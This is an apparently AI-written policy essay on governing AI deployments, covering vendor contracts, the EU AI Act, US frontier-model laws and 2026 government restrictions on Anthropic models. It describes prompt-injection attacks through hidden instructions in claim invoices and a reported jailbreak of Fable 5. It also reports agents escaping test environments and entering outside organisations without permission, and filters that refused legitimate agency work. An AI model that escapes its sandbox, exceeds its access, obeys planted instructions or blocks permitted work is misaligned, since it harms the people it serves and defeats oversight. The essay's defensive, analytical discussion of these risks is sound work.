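The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry group for financial firms, has a whole control on contracts in its AI governance framework. FINOS's *Legal and Contractual Frameworks for AI Systems* gives a financial firm a list of matters to settle with the company that runs a model for it:

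| Subject | What the firm asks for |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Whether the supplier stores them, for how long, who else sees them and whether it trains on them |
| Training data | Information on its sources and characteristics |
| Copyright | Whether the supplier will cover claims over material it used in training |
| Model changes | Timely notice of changes that could affect performance, behaviour or compliance, so that the firm can validate the model again |
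| Security breaches | A procedure and a deadline for telling the firm |
| Responsibilities | A written division of work from development to retirement |

The term on model changes matters most to the insurer because it connects the supplier's notice to what the customer does in response. A clause that gave the customer ten working days to retest, for example, would be much more useful than one that only promised notice, but FINOS does not specify the period.

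FINOS uses softer language for the model's internals. A firm should "seek" rights to understand the general architecture and methods "to the extent feasible and permissible". That is realistic, but a firm can follow the control by asking and getting nothing. The insurer would also need the application company to obtain matching terms from the model provider.

### Owning a risk without seeing inside the model

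One objection to making the deploying organisation own the risk is that it puts the heaviest duties on the company that knows least about the model and can't fix it. A thousand customers might each pay to test the same model and find the same weakness, when the provider could have found it once and fixed it for everyone.

Defenders can reply that a customer can control its exposure to a model without understanding the model. The insurer can refuse to buy the assistant, limit it to small claims or to summaries without suggested payments, or add safeguards, such as a second handler for any claim where the suggested payment is unusually high. Bank supervisors already accept this reasoning. When a bank has to use a model before finishing validation, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

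This reply is quite good for ordinary errors, though its strength depends on the kind of failure. The insurer could run the assistant on 400 closed claims and compare its suggestions with what experienced handlers paid. If the assistant did well on burst pipes and badly on personal injuries, the insurer could use it only for burst pipes. The model provider couldn't easily run that test, because it doesn't have the claims.

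The reply is weaker for deliberate attacks. If one invoice in a thousand contains a hidden instruction, a random sample of 400 has about a 67 per cent chance of containing none. The insurer should also plant hidden instructions in test invoices, but its testers will mostly try tricks they already know. The provider sees attacks on many customers and may know of weaknesses that no single customer would think to look for. ETSI's decision to recommend rather than require the sharing of test findings is therefore most harmful here.

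If every supplier withholds the same information, the insurer must either accept the risk or do without the technology while its competitors use it. Banks have more bargaining power than most customers and long experience with vendors' models, yet they too are looking beyond contracts. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) lists the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal supervisors examine companies that provide services to banks, as a longer-term "tool for vendor accountability". Supporters of direct legal duties on model developers make a broader version of the same argument.

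Making the customer own the risk also assumes that the customer bears the loss. Under ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose their controls partly by cost and in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". That works well enough for overpayments, which the insurer pays for itself. If the assistant underpays 2 per cent of claimants, however, the insurer keeps money it owes them. The insurer might tolerate that error rate, although nobody would have consulted the claimants.

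## The case for legal duties on model developers

Supporters of legal duties on model developers point out that a model can harm people who have never dealt with the developer or any of its customers. A claimant whom the assistant underpays, for example, had no part in any of the contracts behind it.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 support legal duties on model developers. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations without permission. Both developers were testing their models at the time, so a customer's contract or audit would have been little help.

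The argument also applies when there is a customer. The insurer has good reason to pay for tests on burst-pipe claims, but little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. A developer that ran the second test voluntarily might release its model months after a rival that skipped it, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage. California's legislature had harms of this size in mind when it passed an AI law in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

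The case for developer duties is weaker for the underpaid claimant, because that harm also depends on how the insurer uses the model. The EU AI Act puts duties on both developers and users, with different start dates for each.

### What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into products. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, every provider of such a model has to:

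- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give information to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

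The second duty matters most to the application company. The information must give the company "a good understanding" of what the model can and can't do, and include a minimum list of items. The list, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Annex XII*, covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum size of its inputs, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't include evaluation results, so a provider could arguably supply every item without telling the application company how often the model makes mistakes.

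The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to application companies. Application companies get a range for the model's parameter count, such as 50 to 100 billion, while the AI Office gets the count itself. Application companies also learn what types of data the provider used, where it came from and how the provider processed it.

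But the provider tells only the authorities which subjects the data covers, such as healthcare or law, and what it did about bias in the data. The insurer would probably ask about these first. The form has no field for test results.

The Code of Practice partly fills this gap. It is a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), lets an application company ask for any further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The provider has 14 days to answer, unless the circumstances are exceptional. The application company could ask how well the model resists hidden instructions in invoices. The provider could still refuse by claiming the answer is a trade secret, and the chapter doesn't set out how to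 settle such a dispute.

The insurer can't make the same request, because the provider owes this information only to companies that build systems. The Act classes the insurer as a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also requires complainants to explain why they qualify as companies that build on the model. The insurer would therefore have to persuade the application company to complain about a supplier that company depends on. An insurer that had connected a hosted model to its own claims system would have a better chance of qualifying.

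#### The most advanced models

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce risks at the European level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the risks.

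The Code's safety chapter turns these duties into a procedure. The provider first writes a framework explaining how it will manage the risks, and has to confirm it at least two weeks before releasing the model. Before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out, it then:

1. identifies the systemic risks that the model poses;
2. analyses each one;
3. decides whether the risks are acceptable;
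4. if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again.

The provider also runs lighter tests throughout development, at points it chooses in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. The framework must describe the security protections that each level of risk requires. For example, a provider might plan to restrict access to the weights more tightly once a model can help with serious cyberattacks.

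The AI Office receives a report on the model before release, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. After release, the provider has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The provider sets its own thresholds, as in the AI Controls Matrix, because it writes the criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. But it also has to justify those criteria, and the Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

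A provider that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026, according to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### What the Act requires of deployers

The main duties on deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer has to:

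- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the supplier and the authorities if it may pose a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when certain systems make, or help to make, decisions about them.

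The insurer would be a deployer with high-risk duties if it used AI to screen job applicants. It is less clear whether the claims assistant is high-risk. If it isn't, these duties don't apply, and the underpaid claimant would have to rely on other law.

Much of the list resembles customers' responsibilities under the AI Controls Matrix, but Article 26 doesn't require the deployer to audit its suppliers. Article 26 does require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the system's provider immediately, and then the authorities. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a model provider to tell deployers about an incident with its model.

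### Dates and enforcement

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table combines the new dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* with the dates for general-purpose models, including the extra time for older models described in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

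| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules in fields such as employment and education, including deployers' duties |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

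The rules now due in December 2027 were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers. In the sixteen months between those dates, the Commission can fine a model provider for poor documentation, but deployers have no duties under Article 26.

Enforcement so far has consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them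 insufficient, according to Constantin.

The investigation may show that the Act doesn't cover the incidents that best support it. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawyers told the press that this exemption covers the incidents.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", so the Commission could argue that it doesn't apply to a test that reached real companies' computers. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The developers could answer that they never meant to test outside the laboratory, and that Article 55 can't extend to activities that the Act excludes. If the developers are right, the law may not cover accidents that happen before customers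 can buy the model.

### California, New York and Washington

In the United States, developers' duties come mainly from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report on each new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law mainly targets developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

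California's *SB 53* also requires these large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and provides for them to send summaries confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This duty partly addresses the problem of the summer's incidents, because it covers how a developer uses a model inside its own company.

SB 53 has developers explain in a published framework how they assess and reduce risk, but it doesn't prescribe any tests. A developer could therefore choose weak tests, though it would face criticism for them. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the developer must implement what it publishes or face civil penalties. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required extensive testing before launch and a way to shut models down. It would also have imposed strict liability, under which a developer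 can be liable even if it wasn't careless.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law now "closely tracks" California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The biggest difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. That department also supervises insurers, so an insurer's regulator could learn about an incident with a model before the insurer does.

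As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but gave private parties no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

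The federal government has tried to limit these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A draft House bill from June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

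A draft Senate bill from September would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft includes a duty of care for AI companies, which would go further than requiring disclosure. Neither the president's order nor a draft bill repeals a state law, so developers still have to comply with California's.

### Who learns what

The table compares what developers have to disclose under the EU rules, SB 53 and the AI Controls Matrix. The 14-day, two-day and five-day limits come from the Code of Practice. Unlike the two laws, the matrix is voluntary.

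| Information | EU: model providers | California: large frontier developers | AI Controls Matrix: model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is for and how to use it | To application companies at release, with updates; further detail within 14 days of a request | To the public, with each new model | To application companies, in the security manifest; no set deadline |
| Testing and risk | To the AI Office: evaluation results on request, and a report before release for the most advanced models | To the public: how the developer assesses risk. To the Office of Emergency Services, confidentially: risks from internal use | In the model card, which the provider checks at regular intervals |
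| Training data | Summary to the public; types and origins to application companies; subjects covered to authorities on request | No duty under SB 53 | Summary in the model card; sources as the law requires |
| Serious incidents | To the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; two or five days for the incidents described above | To the state; 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | To customers and regulators, promptly, after theft or dangerous alteration of the model |

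Only the matrix calls for a provider to notify customers directly of a serious incident. If attackers stole the weights of the model behind the claims assistant, they could test hidden instructions on their own copy until one worked reliably, then put it in a repair invoice. The insurer would want to start checking invoices more closely that day. Under the Code, the provider would have five days to report a serious breach to the AI Office. The matrix calls for prompt notice to customers, but the insurer would still depend on the application company to pass it on.

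Test results have the same problem. A provider may have found that its model often obeys instructions hidden in scanned documents. The AI Office can request that result, but must keep it confidential. The insurer might learn about the weakness only if the application company thought to ask.

Public information is easier to get but often too general. New York's transparency report includes the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The insurer could use it to check that the model supports German, but not to find out how often the model leaves an old injury out of a medical summary.

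A regulator may be able to do more with raw test results than a claims department could. It can compare providers, and the AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to help. But the AI Office reviews advanced models for large-scale dangers, and a model could pass that review and still be bad at reading medical reports. The insurer's contract should therefore require the application company to use the 14-day procedure on the insurer's behalf and share the answers.

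### Cost, thresholds and help for attackers

Opponents of these laws object to the cost to developers of writing documents, running tests and answering regulators. SB 1047 failed over fears that it would make California's AI companies less competitive. Developers could also have to prepare separate paperwork for three state laws.

Legislators have responded mainly by narrowing the laws. California focuses on developers with large revenues, and New York's amendment now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In Europe, the Code lets small companies comply in simpler ways. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California is starting with transparency to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development.

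This is a good answer for the largest developers, which can afford to publish a framework. The differences between states also look manageable so far. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would usually also meet California's 15-day limit, though it would still have to check each state's definition of an incident. A single federal standard would save some of this work, but a three-year ban on state laws is a large concession if the federal duties turn out to be weak.

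Regulators also need money to hire specialists. Without enough of them, the AI Office could miss what matters even in excellent reports. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

Critics say thresholds can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. The Code's drafters expected the extra duties to cover only 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. But if better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with half the computing power, the new model could fall below the threshold without being any safer. Revenue thresholds can also miss powerful models,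 since a start-up can train one with investors' money before it has many sales.

The drafters suggested thresholds that take account of a model's capabilities. These would fit the purpose better, but a developer can count computing operations more easily than it can measure whether a model would help a hacker. A threshold based on computing power is a reasonable first filter if the regulator can add models below it and exempt harmless ones above it.

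Frontier laws don't help much with a small model that a company has built only to read insurance claims. Such a model might cause thousands of people to be underpaid without posing any catastrophic risk. Supporters can fairly say that these laws were never meant for that problem. The EU's high-risk rules fit it better, if they cover claims handling at all, but they don't start until December 2027.

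Disclosure can also help attackers. If a provider published the exact wording that gets past its model's defences, claimants could copy it into their invoices. The EU and California keep sensitive material confidential for this reason, which protects the model but also withholds the information from customers who need it to defend themselves.

Most customers don't need the exact wording, though. The provider could tell the application company that hidden instructions succeeded in 5 per cent of tests with scanned invoices, but rarely in typed text. An attacker would learn a little from that, mainly to use scans, but the application company would know where to put its filter. The insurer could have a second handler check scanned invoices until the filter was working.

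## Who may restrict a deployment

Customers who are told about a model's weaknesses can decide what to do about them. Sometimes the provider or a government decides for them, by limiting who may use the model or withdrawing it from everyone. In 2026 a provider, a government and a large customer each restricted the use of Anthropic's models, and some of the burden fell on organisations that had no part in those decisions.

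### Limits set by the provider

The AI Controls Matrix sets no threshold at which a provider must withhold a model. Developers of the most advanced models set such thresholds themselves, in the safety frameworks that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice call for. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as breaking into well-defended computers. It then tests each new model for that ability and uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

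OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a "High" model, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A "Critical" model, which could open up new routes, also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. It may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so a competitor's release may lead OpenAI to loosen a restriction.

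A developer whose model crosses a threshold can often still sell it, either with filters or only to selected customers. Anthropic has done both. It sold Claude Fable 5 widely, with safeguards against misuse such as hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), company staff, outside testers and the US and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, so it also monitors use and keeps customers' data for 30 days.

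The 30 days would matter to the insurer because its prompts contain medical records. If it had promised policyholders that no outside company would store those records, using an assistant built on Fable 5 would break that promise.

Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's filters too broad. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an earlier case, from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners to let the agency use the model for its mission. An agency that studies disease will ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger, and a filter that checks only the prompt can't distinguish between them.

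Access programmes deal with this by checking the customer as well as the prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which supplied its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior US officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later extended access to government partners.

To get into a programme like this, a customer has to show at least that its work is defensive. Suppose the insurer's security team wanted such a model to look for holes in the claims system. It could reasonably expect to have to show that:

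- the insurer owns the system or has the owner's permission to attack it;
- a short list of named staff will use the model, with logins that others can't borrow;
- somebody reviews what they ask it to do;
- the team can fix what it finds, or report it privately to whoever can.

The insurer would struggle with the first item, because the application company runs the assistant in a cloud provider's data centre. Smaller customers may struggle with all four. A programme that admits mainly large companies and government agencies would make the organisations with the weakest defences wait longest, although some of them would benefit when a large software supplier used the model to fix its products.

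### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

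The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This account comes from the company whose product was suspended, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share with it.

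Two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A government can therefore get a provider to restrict who uses a model, as well as to shut it off.

Enterprises that had built on Fable 5 lost access to it for twelve full weekdays, with no notice. Suppose the insurer processes 200 claims a day through an assistant built on that model, and handlers need another fifteen minutes to read each file without it. Over twelve days, they would spend 600 extra hours on 2,400 claims. The insurer could pay overtime or let claimants wait. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an application company that had kept an older one ready could have avoided most of the extra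 work.

A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A US company with a few foreign staff might have kept its access if its supplier could have relied on such controls. They would not help a British insurer, because nearly all of its claims handlers are foreign nationals under US law.

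Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would stop essentially all new releases. It said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### Blocking a model through a court

Anthropic had a proposal for such a process. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company's representatives had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), it would work roughly like this:

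1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most advanced models.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The government asks a judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model's release or use.
4. The judge can do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

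The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthropic described the June evidence as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. If that description is correct, the evidence would have fallen far short of this standard, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. The rule Anthropic proposed would therefore have protected its own product. It would also have protected its customers, who would probably have heard about a court case before losing the model.

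Safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The June directive supports that last point, since the government needed only one letter, without a judge's approval, and the models were off the same day.

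The word "imminent" is the weakest part of the draft. An evaluator might find that a model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. If nobody is known to be planning an attack, and one might take a year to prepare, a judge could easily decide that the risk is grave but not imminent. The model might then have been on sale for months by the time anyone discovered a plot.

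The evaluators' pay is another weakness. Developers may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but if the developer also chooses its evaluator, an evaluator known for harsh reports could still get no clients.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

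A better rule might let the government suspend a model immediately for a few days. The suspension would then lapse unless a judge saw evidence of serious danger. The rule could also stop requiring that the gravest harms be imminent. Customers would still face sudden but short outages, and the government would have to explain its action to someone outside the executive branch.

### The Pentagon as a customer

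A customer can restrict a model more simply, by declining to use it. But the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, began because the provider wanted to limit what the customer did.

Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for terms allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude couldn't yet do autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the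 limits.

Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The department reasoned that a supplier that objected to some uses might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the buyer's case more moderately, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty a military can't plan around. Enterprises have a similar worry about any provider that can change its usage policy after they have built a product on its model.

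#### Two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in two different courts, and the results conflict.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers sabotage and subversion by "an adversary" | The 2018 Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere? | It can't access, alter or shut down a model it has already delivered | It shapes each new version through training, and the department will need new versions |
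| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on evidence the government hadn't rebutted that a Claude model doesn't change after delivery, that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. The two usage limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. She also found it hard to reconcile the designation with an email that a senior official sent Anthropic the next day saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She held that the department could choose another supplier but couldn't punish Anthropic for its views.

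The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted much less of this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas as writing that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but Katsas answered that the department couldn't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and would have to take later versions that Anthropic had trained as it saw fit.

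Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading would force the next supplier to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, develops this objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling treats open contract terms as a threat.

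The two rulings can both stand, because the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

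Katsas was right that a customer depends on its supplier for the next version. But the department could test that version before accepting it, and could keep running the old one, which Anthropic couldn't alter, while it looked for a replacement. The risk is that the department would fall behind, which a customer can manage with an ordinary exit plan. The argument for treating that risk as a security threat depends mostly on how broadly Congress wrote the 2018 law.

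The insurer is more exposed than the Pentagon was because it uses a model that somebody else hosts. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for its customers on the day the order arrived.

#### Companies outside the dispute

The designation also affected companies that had no part in the dispute over autonomous weapons. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court in the California case that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War and, under a general licence, as a tool for writing the department's software. After the September ruling, however, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

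A contractor might replace a supplier's model even where the law doesn't require it, because replacing a model is easier than winning back a defence contract. If the application company behind the claims assistant also sold to defence contractors, it might switch models for all its customers instead of maintaining two versions. The insurer would then get a new model because of a dispute over military contracts.

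### Planning for the loss of a model

An insurer can lose access to a model because a provider restricts it, a government bans it, or a supplier stops offering it. The insurer needs a different fallback for each case.

| What happened | What customers lost | Notice | Fallback that would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control directive | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | An older Anthropic model or another provider's |
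| Pentagon designation | All Anthropic products in the department's systems | Up to 180 days | Another provider's model only |
| Application company changes supplier (hypothetical) | The model the insurer tested | Whatever the contract specifies | The new model, once the insurer has tested it |

A backup from the same provider takes less work to maintain, since prompts written for one Claude model usually need less rewriting for another. Such a backup would have been enough in June but useless to the Pentagon's offices. The insurer's risk looks more like the risk in June, so an older model from the same provider plus a manual process is a reasonable minimum. A hospital that used AI to sort emergency patients should probably pay for a second provider.

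The AI Controls Matrix takes its continuity controls from the Cloud Controls Matrix. They call for organisations to write continuity plans and exercise them at least once a year. For one of these exercises, the insurer could have its claims handlers work for a day without the assistant. If they have relied on it for two years, some may never have read a full claim file by themselves. It would be better for the insurer to find that out in a drill than on the Monday after an order arrives on a Friday night.

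In a second exercise, the insurer can run the backup model on the same closed claims it used to test the assistant, and repeat the test whenever the main or backup model changes. Otherwise, the insurer could switch models in an emergency and begin underpaying people without noticing.

The exit controls mainly concern data. Under the Cloud Controls Matrix, contracts specify what data the customer can get back when the agreement ends, in what format, how long the supplier stores it and when the supplier deletes it. For the claims assistant, the returned data should include the prompt and output logs, which the insurer needs if a claimant disputes a payment a year later. It should also include any instructions and test cases the insurer wrote, which it would need to set up a replacement.

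These controls assume a supplier that is able to carry on during the handover. A government order may leave no handover at all, so the contract needs some terms of its own:

- The application company tells the insurer about any restriction on the model as soon as the law allows, even if it hopes to resolve the problem quickly.
- It names the backup model in advance and gives the insurer a chance to test it.
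- It copies the insurer's logs to storage that the insurer controls, every day.
- The insurer stops paying for any feature it can't use, and may leave if the restriction lasts longer than, say, thirty days.

The application company will probably resist the last term, since it can't control what a government does. But it chose the model and could have kept a second one ready, which the insurer couldn't do for it.

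### Evidence that a restriction reduces misuse

Customers would have more reason to accept these burdens if they knew what the restrictions achieved. The number of attacks that a restricted model no longer helps with is a poor measure of this, because attackers can get help elsewhere.

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a week to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 980. Withdrawing the model prevents the other 20, but if the people behind 15 of them get the same help from a rival's model, the withdrawal has prevented only five. Everyone who used the model to find and fix flaws also loses it. The most important factual claim in Anthropic's statement is therefore that other public models matched what the June jailbreak revealed. If that is true, the suspension can have prevented very little misuse of that kind.

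The suspension also created a chance to measure how much suspicious use shifts to other models. Anthropic could check whether the accounts it had flagged for suspicious use of Fable 5 moved to its older models after 12 June, and whether their requests succeeded there. Other developers could look for a rise in similar requests over the same weeks. They would need to publish only the totals. Nineteen days is short and some attacks surface months later, so a small shift would be hard to detect, but a large one should show up.

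A developer could report both how often skilled testers get past a filter and how often the filter refuses legitimate requests, because either rate is easy to improve by worsening the other. The insurer's fraud investigators, for instance, need to ask how people forge repair invoices. A filter that refused every such question would give forgers no help, but it would also be useless to the investigators.

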